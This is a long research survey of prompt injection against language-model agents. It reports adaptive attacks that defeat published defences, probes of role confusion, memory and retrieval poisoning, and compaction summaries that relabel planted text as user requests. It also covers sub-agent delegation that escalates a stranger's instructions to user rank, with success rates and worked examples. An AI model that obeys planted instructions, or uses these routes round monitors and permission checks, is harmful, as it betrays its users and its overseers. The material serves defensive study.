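The gains extend well beyond the simple training tasks, as many of these conversations could not be graded by a script. When Guo and colleagues left out the harmless requests, the model resisted slightly more attacks, but its average score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.83. They describe the losses in chat quality as slight, but most conversations contain no conflict, so users would meet the lower quality far more often than the model would stop an attack. The perfect score on injections comes from a fixed set of attacks, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would resist an attacker who can adapt.

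*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, October 2026) identified a gap in the IH-Challenge tasks. Each conflict in them involves a constraint, a limit on how the model may do its task. None sets one goal against another, although many injections do, for example by telling an agent that is checking an invoice to send a file.

They generated 9,544 examples of the missing kind. In one, the system message asks the model to put the user's message inside tags, while the user's message asks it to swap uppercase and lowercase letters in the system message. Ordinary code computes both answers, so training needs no judge.

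Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues measured resistance as a model's score with a conflict divided by its score without one. After retraining, resistance rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B, while average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points. In one test case, the user asked only for an analysis of a project, but the original Qwen model tried to run an installer because a README contained an instruction to do so. The retrained model summarised the project and asked before running the installer. They did not test attacks designed against their trained models.

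If models have learned to distrust tool results, a developer might protect any prompt by presenting untrusted text as the result of a made-up tool call. Researchers tested this in 2026 on seven models that graded other models' answers, which might contain text meant to win a good grade. For each prompt layout, three attacker models each ran six searches for one text that would work on every question.

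The wrapping did not reliably help any model, and it usually made attacks more successful when the task was to mark mathematics answers as right or wrong. With GPT-5.4, the upper quartile of attack success on that task was 97% with wrapping and 0% with only a system-message warning not to trust the answer. One possible reason is that tool results are usually accurate in training, so models learn to believe them. The study was small and used default settings, with little or no reasoning for most models. When the researchers replayed the mathematics attacks on GPT-5.4 mini with more reasoning, wrapping no longer looked worse than the alternatives, but 27% of attacks on the wrapped prompt still succeeded.

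### Attacks designed for the defence

Most of these results come from attacks not designed for the defence being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks for twelve published defences, most of them with reported attack success close to zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

All their attacks repeat a loop of proposing texts, scoring how well each one works against the defended system, and using the best to produce the next batch. Some attacks used the model's gradients to choose changes to the text, some used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model, and others had a language model rewrite the most promising texts. The team also ran a contest with over 500 people and $20,000 in prizes.

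| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against harmful requests | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against harmful requests | 100% |
| StruQ | Separate channels and fine-tuning | Every case tested |
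| Meta-SecAlign | Preference training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model looks for attacks | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | A separate model looks for attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

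The rows are not comparable, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defence's original benchmark. RPO and Circuit Breakers also address a different problem, users who ask for harmful material. The spotlighting result seems to apply to delimiters, the version that Hines and colleagues had advised against, so it doesn't show how well datamarking or encoding would have done.

Many of the successful attack texts did not tell the model to ignore anything. Some presented the attacker's task as a step that the user's task required, and a detector could not flag these without also blocking many legitimate messages. Against StruQ, most of the successful texts imitated a system message.

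The percentages measure how often a persistent attacker eventually finds a text that works, not how often a single malicious email succeeds. In the reinforcement learning attacks, for instance, the attacker had 32 sessions of five tries for each case and saw a score after every try. An outsider emailing a company would not normally see how its agent reacted, but if the company uses a commercial product, the attacker can often buy the same product to practise on.

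SecAlign, which was not among the twelve, also did much worse against adaptive attacks. According to *May I have your Attention* (2025), it had withstood nearly all injections produced by ordinary GCG. Narisetty and colleagues cite later tests in which an adapted GCG succeeded 88% of the time on one benchmark and 46% on another. The tests they cite also include an attack built around the model's architecture, which succeeded 85% to 95% of the time against StruQ, SecAlign and a successor.

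Nasr and colleagues argue that testing a defence against a small, fixed set of attacks is misleading, because the defence can fit that set without stopping other attacks. They consider automated adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient, since a defence that survives them may still be unsafe. They also warn that language models used to grade the outcomes can be fooled.

People who have been given full details of how the system works should attack it as well. On a subset of the scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the contestants together succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to try to break their own defence by hand and to release it in a form that others can easily attack.

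### Training against an attacker that adapts

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues accept the criticism in a 2026 revision of their paper, writing that Meta-SecAlign remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks. They report that GCG still succeeds 47.1% of the time against the 70B model, compared with 98.1% without the defence.

Nasr and colleagues had pointed to image recognition, where training against a fixed list of attacks failed and only training that searched for new attacks as the model improved gave meaningful robustness. Some methods from 2026 apply this to prompt injection. *CoER* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender against each other and against earlier versions of the opponent. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) rewards its attacker for variety, so that the defender doesn't just learn to resist one trick. *Mitigating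 Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses adaptive attackers for testing instead. It uses reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each model, with or without the defence, and the attacker then makes eight attempts on each of 108 unseen cases.

IH-Challenge, like *CoER*, generates new attacks during training. Milad Nasr and Kai Xiao worked on both IH-Challenge and *The Attacker Moves Second*. To test the trained model, GPT-5 Mini-R, Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack it and GPT-5 Mini, refining their attempts as they went. Those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type. The attackers beat GPT-5 Mini on 36.2% of tasks and GPT-5 Mini-R on 11.7%, even though they made more attempts per task against GPT-5 Mini-R (52 on average, compared with 33). When a second copy of GPT-5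 Mini-R checked each answer for violations, their success rate against the trained model fell to 7.1%.

Guo and colleagues trained an automated attacker specifically against GPT-5 Mini-R. It had little success at first but gradually improved. The output check slowed its progress but did not stop it.

These figures are much better than those Nasr and colleagues obtained for StruQ or Meta-SecAlign, but the tests were different. The people attacking GPT-5 Mini-R faced the same 19 types of task it had trained on, such as keeping a PIN secret. Someone attacking an accounts assistant would instead plant text in an invoice to try to trigger a payment. For injections in tool results, Guo and colleagues report only tests with fixed attacks.

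## How models judge who is speaking, and why they get it wrong

A model that obeys a planted instruction may have mistaken it for the user's own, or may have registered the true source and obeyed anyway. The output looks the same in both cases, so scoring only the answers cannot distinguish them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined models' internals in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They conclude that models infer who wrote a text mainly from how it sounds, and much less from the role tokens around it, which they call tags.

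### Role probes

As a model processes a token, each layer computes a list of numbers for it, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the token from those numbers. Ye and colleagues wanted a probe that predicts which role's tags surround a token. Ordinary conversations are poor training data for this, because text in user tags nearly always reads like a user's request. A probe trained on them might learn to recognise the writing style rather than the tags.

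They therefore took 250 passages of web text that belonged to no role and put a copy of each inside the tags for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool messages. The copies have the same words, so only the tags can explain a difference between their hidden states. In some models, assistant text must follow a block of reasoning, so it appears later in the context. The researchers added filler of matching length before the other copies so that position would not reveal the role. They also excluded the hidden states of the tags.

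For each layer, the probe learns a list of weights w_r and a constant b_r for every role r. Given a token's hidden state h, the probability of role r is:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

The sum runs over all roles. Ye and colleagues call a token's probability of the user role its "Userness" and its probability of the tool role its "Toolness". If a token has high Userness, its hidden state resembles the one that user tags produce in neutral text.

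### Style against tags

The researchers first tried the probes on a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. With the correct tags in place, the probes assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% for the reasoning role, and assigned the user's text and the model's answers 5% or less. When the researchers removed every tag, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role and 2% for the user role.

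In a larger test with 200 conversations and four open models, Ye and colleagues compared real users' messages in user tags with the same messages in tool tags, which is roughly where a command planted in a web page would appear.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
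| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness in tool tags fell by only 3 to 12 percentage points, whereas it would be close to zero if the tags determined the result. These figures come from the middle layers, but style already dominated in the early layers, and the tags did not regain influence in later layers.

The probes show that writing style and tags move the model's hidden state in the same direction, and that style moves it further. This is a narrower claim than Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space" (the model's internal representation). The model could also encode the true tag in another part of the hidden state, where a probe trained on neutral text might miss it. The probe scores therefore matter most if they predict the model's behavior.

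### From confusion to obedience

To test this, Ye and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a file of passwords to an outside site. They kept the command the same but used 212 versions of the text around it, some of which claimed that the command came from the user, a tool or the assistant. They ran 1,000 attempts and measured the Userness of the command alone. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the lowest Userness band and 70% in the highest.

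Versions that claimed to come from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Such claims might make attacks more effective whatever their effect on the hidden state, so a regression controlled for the claimed role. It still found a strong link between Userness and attack success, estimating that a rise of ten percentage points in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. In a related attack, fabricated text in the style of a model's own reasoning raised the success rate against late-2025 models from near zero to about 60%. Ye and colleagues report that closed frontier models now mostly resist this attack.

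The link between confusion and obedience is weaker across models. In a separate test, ordinary injections succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b but at most 2% against the other models, including gpt-oss-120b. Yet the two gpt-oss models had almost the same Userness for mislabelled text. Ye and colleagues argue that models resist injections either by recognising the text's true role or by remembering attack patterns from training, and that current models do the second. A model could also resist by recognising that sending out passwords has nothing to do with summarising a web page, whoever asked for it.

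The four probed models have 20 to 120 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't run the same test on closed models such as Claude or GPT, because probes need access to hidden states. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the probes to two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They measured how closely planted text resembled system text, so this was a related test, not a replication. They report that a random successful attack had a 0.82 chance of scoring higher on this measure than a random harmless prompt on Qwen, and a 0.80 chance on Gemma, where 0.5 is guesswork. For failed attacks, the chances were 0.63 and 0.76.

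Those results fit the theory, with some reservations. To get more successes to study, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with versions that presented the planted instruction as authoritative. These versions made up 234 of Gemma's 569 successes, and their wording could itself make the planted text more like system text. A measure of how far the model's attention moved from the user's task to the planted text also did better than the role probes, at 0.95 and 0.89.

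Another detector, trained to recognise injections, scored failed attacks higher than successful ones. This suggests that a model can register an attack and that doing so may help it refuse. But Gupta and Tembey cite a study in which Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model, explicitly recognised the risk and still took no defensive action. This happened in 47% of the 634 turns where a probe had correctly flagged an injection, and confusion about who was speaking can't fully explain those cases.

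### Claims of rank against system and user roles

Models also weigh a message's role against what its text claims about its author. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 on 1,200 prompts, each with two incompatible rules, such as writing only in English and writing only in French. When the system message contained the rule that should take priority and the user message contained the other, the models followed only the system message's rule 9.6% to 45.8% of the time on average. When given just one rule, they followed it at least 74.8% of the time.

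Geng and colleagues then put both rules in one user message and attributed them to sources of different standing. One version attributed them to a chief executive and an intern, another to the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, and a third to 90% of experts and a minority. The table shows how often three of the models followed the rule with the stronger backing.

| Model | System over user | Authority | Expertise | Consensus |
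|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 34.2% | 38.1% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 26.6% | 27.6% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7% | 56.2% | 57.6% | 61.5% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that such claims sway models more than system and user roles do. Every rate is higher than the one for roles, but the comparison is indirect because no prompt set a system message against a user's claim of authority. Each rule also had the stronger backing in half of the prompts, so a model that ignored the backing could score up to 50%. Qwen's rise from 10% to between 34% and 47% might come only from moving both rules into one message, where neither has the advantage of being the user's latest message.

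GPT-4o mini provides the clearest evidence, exceeding 50% on all three kinds of claim. Claude's 53.2% for consensus averages 75.6% with the rules in one order and 30.8% in the other. There could still be an effect at lower rates, since some answers satisfied neither rule.

The probes partly explain why system messages are weak. In gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues found that a token's resemblance to system text depended mostly on how early it came. Untagged text at the start scored close to 100%, while a genuine system message inserted 100 tokens later scored about 5%. On 160 prompts from *Control Illusion*, the ratio of system to user scores predicted fairly well whether the user's rule would override the system's. Given a random prompt where it did and another where it didn't, the ratio ranked them correctly 74% of the time, compared with 59% for a prediction from the number of tokens.

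The best newer models handle role conflicts far better. *IH-Benchmark and the Instruction Hierarchy Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a test of 37 models on conflicts between system and user and between user and tool. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the ranking 98.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 97.5%, but the open model Qwen 3 235B did so only 20.5% of the time. Geng and colleagues used a different test, but the low rates they found clearly no longer describe the leading models.

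Newer evidence on claims of rank is mixed, and mostly concerns which answer a model accepts, not whose instructions it follows. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), a user's claimed expertise mainly made GPT-5.4 give way more when it was already uncertain. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports that models' answers shifted in proportion to an endorser's stated expertise. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), however, credentials alone had no clear effect, and telling a model to defer to its partner worked better. An attacker who can write into the context can claim credentials or tell the model to defer.

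### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives researchers another way to tell mistakes about sources from failures to act on them. Kariyappa and Suh divide the process into identifying the relevant instructions, resolving conflicts between them and carrying out the decision. They took existing tests in which a user's message conflicts with a system instruction and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two. Ordinary code checked each answer. For each failure, a language model read the reasoning and identified the first step that went wrong.

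Failures generally increased with distance, but the reasons varied. With no inserted exchanges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly identified both formatting rules and chose the wrong one. With eight, it more often missed the system's rule altogether. On tests about protecting secrets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed at the last step. In one case, it noted that it must not reveal an access code, then rewrote its system instructions as pseudocode that included the access code. Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge that written reasoning is not a complete record of what a model computes, but confusion about who had said what does not easily explain that answer.

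Models can also correctly identify a conflict between instructions when asked about it, but still handle it wrongly in their replies. In one test, the system message required Gemma-4-31B to write only in English, and a later user message asked for French. Gemma's compliance with the system message fell from 61.7% when the researchers inserted one exchange into the conversation to zero when they inserted eight. When they asked it separately whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it nearly always answered correctly.

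Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build two fixes that need no training. An input monitor runs a second copy of the model alongside the first to look for conflicts. If it finds one, the harness discards the answer in progress, adds a warning to the context and starts again. An output monitor checks the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if necessary. On harmless requests, the input monitor increased the median response time by 17% and the output monitor by 48%.

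The output monitor cut failures to follow formatting rules by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. On AgentDojo, either monitor reduced attack success against Gemma from 3.69% to zero without reducing utility. Adaptive attacks were harder to stop. The input monitor reduced their success by 56% against Gemma, 45% against GPT-5.3 and less against Claude. The input monitor had flagged nearly all the attacks that still succeeded, so those attacks worked even though the model had received a specific warning.

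All four models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may fail in other places. The diagnosis also covers only conflicts between system and user messages, and a command hidden in a tool result may cause more confusion about its source.

### What no rule can learn from the text alone

Better training could reduce all these errors, but Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, identify a limit that would remain even for a perfect reader. Suppose an email gives a new bank account number for a supplier. In one case, the supplier wrote it. In another, a thief who owns that account wrote exactly the same words. Everything a defence can see, including the user's request, is identical in both cases, so its decision must be the same too. If it allows the payment in both cases, it will pay the thief in the second, and if it refuses in both, it will turn away the supplier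 in the first.

They state in Proposition 1 that if the model may behave in any way at all, no deterministic defence that relies only on the request and on information inside the model can guarantee that it never admits an unauthorised action. However, a defence that refuses everything does guarantee this, though they note elsewhere that it completes no tasks. Their proof rules out only a defence that blocks every unauthorised action and also allows every authorised one.

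Randomising the defence does not avoid this problem. If a defence allows the payment with probability p, it wrongly pays the thief with probability p and wrongly refuses the supplier with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to one.

The assumption of identical text matters more, because most planted instructions do not look exactly like legitimate ones, and a trained model can therefore still be right most of the time. The proposition also assumes that an attacker can write whatever the authorised author would write. If the genuine email had to contain a secret only the supplier knew, a thief could not produce the same text.

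The proof also requires that nothing in x reveals the author. If the harness adds a label that names the author and that outsiders can't forge, the two cases become (x, supplier) and (x, thief). A rule can then treat them differently, so Proposition 1 no longer applies. But a guarantee would still require the model to respect the label every time, which Buckley and Schroeder de Witt refuse to assume. Role tags are already labels that outsiders can't forge by typing, and Ye and colleagues' results show how weakly some models respond to them. *Conflux* therefore has a program outside the model check the permissions of everyone whose text influenced an action.

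Even a model that respected every label would need labels with enough detail. If the supplier's email and the thief's both carry only the mail tool's tag, the model cannot tell them apart by their labels. Labels must also cover influence that leaves no text behind. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt give the example of an attacker who controls a message gateway, forwards one genuine message and withholds another that contradicts it. The label on the delivered message is correct, but the attacker has still influenced the decision.

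Their Proposition 2 gives the opposite limit, that records kept outside the model can't determine which of two permitted actions to take. A bookkeeper may be allowed both to pay an invoice today and to schedule it for its due date. The records of authorship and permission are the same in both cases, so only her request shows which one she wants. She could click a button, which an ordinary program can handle, but if she writes a sentence, the agent's model has to interpret it.

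The model's judgement about whose instruction counts still matters when a program checks permissions. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to hold a payment until its due date, but a colleague has added a line to a shared document telling it to pay at once. Both people are allowed to approve payments, so the payment passes the check. Whether the agent waits depends on whether the model follows the bookkeeper or the document.

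## Where provenance is lost: retrieval, memory, summaries and delegation

Programs that check permissions and models that rank their sources both need a record of who wrote each piece of text. Pipelines often lose that record because they cut up documents, save notes for later, summarise long sessions and pass work between agents, and each of these steps can keep the text without recording who wrote it.

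### Errors in the first label

The provenance record can be wrong from the start. Narisetty and colleagues note that every labelling scheme relies on something outside it to decide where a newly arrived text came from. They found this step under-specified in every system they surveyed. The usual shortcut is to trust whatever the user enters.

Willison (2023) warned in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* that this shortcut fails if somebody tricks a user into pasting in untrusted text. It can also fail without any trick, as with the pasted article in OpenAI's example.

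Stronger authentication doesn't solve this. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) describe a defence that cryptographically authenticates each user message as it arrives, but they count pasted text as the user's own. The defence can show that a user submitted the text, but not that the user wrote it.

A developer can also forget to label a source, and the system then needs a default. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduced FIDES, an experimental feature that labels what an agent reads as trusted or untrusted. In the version announced in May 2026, unlabelled tools counted as trusted, so an unlabelled mail tool would have delivered a fraudster's email as trusted text.

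Microsoft has since made unlabelled tool output untrusted by default, so a forgotten label now tends to block a sensitive action instead of allowing it. But a separate default still treats an individual content item without a label as trusted, on the assumption that it came from the developer.

Even a correct label may cover too much data. In Microsoft's example, a tool fetches a bug report and returns the title, body and author's name as one item with one label. An invoice's amount and bank account would share a label in the same way.

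Labels can also change in storage. When a harness saves a conversation and reloads it, it normally takes each message's role from the saved copy. Microsoft warns that an attacker who controls the storage could alter those roles to raise a message's rank, and advises developers to treat a session from an untrusted source as untrusted input.

### Retrieval

Before an agent can search a collection of documents, software splits each document into chunks, and an embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its content. When a request arrives, the software converts it into numbers too and selects the chunks whose numbers are closest. A second model may rerank them. The harness then pastes the highest-ranked chunks into the context, one after another.

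As *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* describes, the embedding model processes each chunk independently, so a chunk from the middle of a contract is embedded without the letterhead from the first page. The ranking depends on a passage's topic, so a stranger's paragraph on paying suppliers can rank as high as the finance department's. A developer can store the author's name with each chunk, but the language model receives it only if the harness adds it to the context.

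An attacker who can add a document to the collection therefore mainly has to make it resemble the expected question. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested this with passages containing false information, planted in three question-answering benchmarks. Each passage included a short added fragment to bring it closer to the target question. Even with the shortest fragment, the software retrieved the planted passages at rates of 0.86 on Natural Questions, 0.97 on MS-MARCO and 1.0 on HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, the rate was 1.0 even without a fragment, presumably because the false passages were already about the right subject.

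These rates measure only how often the passages reached the context, not how often a model treated them as true. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) traced planted data through to the conclusions of three AI systems that carried out research tasks. The attack fully succeeded in about half of the 450 runs and partially succeeded in another 9.8%.

The systems' resistance seemed to vary with the wording of the user's prompt, but *Distributed Denial of Science* attributes much of this apparent resistance to differences in retrieval. The systems retrieved the planted data in 76.7% of runs under the prompt labelled "Critical", compared with 90.7% under the "Minimal" prompt. Often they had never found the data, so they had no chance to recognise it as false. Checking only the final answers would not have distinguished this from scepticism.

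### Memory

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways a note gets into this long-term memory:

- A text that the agent reads tells it to remember something.
- The system prompt asks the agent to save useful information, and the agent decides that something qualifies.
- The harness condenses a long session and stores the result.
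- The agent turns a task it has just completed into a skill for later use.

The content an agent saves to memory can come from a web page or an email. Typically, no program checks what the model decides to save before it is stored, and agents have no robust way to track where an entry came from. An agent might read on a web page that a supplier has changed banks and save the new account number. A month later, it might retrieve the number as an established fact, with no record that it came from a web page.

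An attacker can do this by planting text where the agent will read it, without writing to the memory directly or using the agent as its user would. Most earlier work on memory poisoning assumed the attacker had one of those two kinds of access, according to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026). The attack is also hard to trace, because a retrieved document can alter an agent's memory weeks before the change has any effect, as Chu (2026) notes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*.

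Dash and colleagues tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, on 3,240 cases. In each case, the agent did an ordinary task that involved reading planted content. The researchers then inspected its memory and made a related request in a new session to see whether the stored content had any effect. The "Used later" columns give the share of stored entries that affected the agent's behavior.

| Planted content | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used later | HERMES: stored | HERMES: used later |
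|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that takes effect when the user gives a routine reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated until a summary keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact that looks useful | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Task that the agent turns into a skill | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% |
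| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. Both systems ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from the software around it. HERMES saves information more readily and condenses its memory sooner. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. A sentence from a web page can therefore end up in HERMES's system prompt, one of the most trusted parts of the next session's context.

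HERMES can also revise its own skills. It treats each step that runs without an error as confirmed and builds later versions around it, so a planted step can become harder to remove the more often the agent uses it.

The results cover a single open model from 2025, and newer models may save less of what attackers plant. The test also simplified delivery in the email, Slack and web-browsing cases, where the harness supplied the planted text in a block marked as external. Planted text still got into memory, even though it was correctly labeled on arrival and the agent had instructions to treat it as untrusted.

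Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection filters on this content. The best, PromptArmor, flagged 84% of the planted text that contained commands or other telltale patterns, but only 43% of the text that read like ordinary information. Adapting it to memory attacks did not help. The researchers recommend recording the source of every entry when the agent saves it, so that the harness can set aside entries from untrusted sources. Others propose signing the entries as well.

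### Summaries

When a session approaches the model's context limit, the harness has a model summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. The summary mixes what the user asked for with what the agent read, all in the summarising model's words.

Fei and colleagues recorded 100 automatic compactions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 1,008 in Codex. In every one, the harness put the summary into the new context as a user message. They found the same design in the code of eight other harnesses. A summary that mentions somebody's request can therefore turn it into a request from the user. This can also happen without an attacker. In August 2026, a Codex user reported that a summary had presented the assistant's own plan as something the user had authorised.

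Fei and colleagues measured the effect on security using Progent, a defence in which a language model turns the user's request into a policy listing the permitted tools and the values they may receive. An ordinary program enforces the policy on every call. In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. The agent reads a transaction containing an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. The harness then compacts the session, and the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent then uses that summary to write a new policy that permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker.

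One experiment compared the results when Progent wrote its next policy from different texts. The tasks came from AgentDojo's banking environment, and GPT-4o mini, a small older model, wrote the summaries.

| Text after compaction | Policies containing the attacker's account |
|---|---|
| Only a request to continue | 0 of 30 |
| The user's earlier request, restated | 0 of 30 |
| Summary without the injected text, as a user message | 0 of 16 |
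| Full summary, as a user message | 16 of 30 |
| The same full summary, as a tool result | 0 of 28 |

The same summary was harmless as a tool result because Progent generates its policy only from the user's message and so never read the summary. The zero therefore doesn't mean that Progent detected an attack.

Progent's own code also generates just one policy per session, which a later summary can't change. With a fixed policy, the agent completed 7 of 60 second tasks, compared with 41 of 60 when the policy could change, so Fei and colleagues modified Progent to generate a new policy for each request. The weakness they describe is therefore in the modified version, but it matters more widely because the permission reviewers in current products also judge each action against the user's messages.

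Newer models write safer summaries when the planted text is a command. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 marked the attacker's account as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that included it. When the account appeared as ordinary data, they mostly did not mark it.

One test closely resembles the invoice case. The user gives the agent their landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. An attacker wrote the notice, which gives a different account number but doesn't tell the agent to do anything. The harness compacts the session into a summary, and the user then asks the agent to pay the rent. When GPT-4o wrote the policy from the summary, it allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). When GPT-5.5 wrote the policy, it did so in 59% of cases. Policies written from the user's own words never allowed the payment to the attacker. In a follow-up with GPT-5.4 mini as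 the agent, the attacker received the money in 33 of 80 episodes.

Fei and colleagues also prove a limit on what better summaries could achieve. Let p_L be the probability that a system allows a payment to the account in a document when a legitimate source wrote the document, and p_A the probability when an attacker did. If the system sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote it, then:

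p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

P_L and P_A are the distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, measures how different they are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of genuine account details must also accept at least 85% of forged ones. This extends the argument in *Conflux* about two identical emails to texts that are merely similar. A model can learn to mark commands addressed to an agent because they rarely appear in genuine notices, but an account number is a weaker sign of forgery because genuine notices routinely contain one.

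The obvious remedy is to stop treating summaries as the user's words. OpenAI did this on 15 October 2026 for Guardian, the model that reviews risky actions in Codex, by attributing summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues tested versions from before and after the change, using a saved session whose summary they had altered to say, falsely, that the user had requested a payment. The earlier version approved 5 of 33 payments, and the later one approved none.

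Their own defence gives the policy writer only the user's authenticated messages, copied word for word, while the agent still reads the summary. In 40 attacked episodes, this reduced successful attacks from 7 to 0 and raised the number of user tasks completed from 9 to 13. Five of the 40 policies still allowed the attacker's payment because the users had not specified whom to pay and had left details such as the account number to a document.

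### Delegation and stored tasks

An agent that delegates work starts a new context, and the harness has to give the task a message role there. Claude Code, Codex and similar products present the task as a user message. This is reasonable and fits Anthropic's rule that an orchestrator is a principal for its sub-agents. But the orchestrator may have taken the task from a file or web page, in which case a stranger's text has the authority of a user's request.

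He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, call this instruction privilege escalation. They sort text into three levels:

tool < user < system-effective

The tool level covers files, web pages and other tool results. The user level covers user messages and delegated tasks. The system-effective level covers everything the harness places above ordinary user messages, such as system prompts, developer messages and the standing instructions of custom sub-agents.

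Let P(c) be the level at which a piece of content c first enters the agent, and let P_k(c) be its level after the harness has carried it into k further contexts. Escalation occurs when:

P_k(c) > P(c)

The definition concerns only the rise in level, so escalation can occur even if the text is harmless. Compaction also meets the definition when text from a tool result reappears in a user message, and so does HERMES when it copies saved notes into the system prompt.

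In escalation, a text has the wrong role, so even a model that followed roles perfectly would obey it. This differs from the role confusion that Ye and colleagues studied, where the role is correct but the model misjudges the text.

He and colleagues tested six coding harnesses on 13 attack objectives, which included stealing credentials, deleting data and opening remote access. They first left the planted instructions at the tool level and tried three known kinds of attack, with up to ten attempts for each. They then tried to achieve the same objectives through a sub-agent, again with up to ten attempts. An objective counted as achieved if any attempt succeeded. The table shows the results without automatic permission review.

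| Harness and model | Best result at tool level | After delegation | Success per attempt, delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |

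Most of the unsuccessful attacks failed before the text reached a sub-agent as a user message. Once it did, at least 96% of attacks succeeded on every harness. Three of the harnesses offer automatic permission reviewers, but these did not prevent the attacks because they relied on the same wrong label.

The change of role may not explain the whole difference. In one case, GPT-5.5 read a server program, recognised that it would let outsiders run commands, and refused to start it. When the orchestrator delegated the same job, a sub-agent running GPT-5.5 started the server straight away. The sub-agent received the request under a higher role, but it also received only a short task, without the material that had led the first agent to refuse.

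Another experiment by He and colleagues gives clearer evidence that rank matters. When they put openly harmful instructions in the system prompt of a custom sub-agent, five of the six harnesses carried out between 7 and 13 of the 13 objectives, compared with 0 to 7 at the tool level. The sixth, Claude Code, refused them all. When the instructions pointed to a separate script instead of spelling out the harm, all six harnesses achieved all 13.

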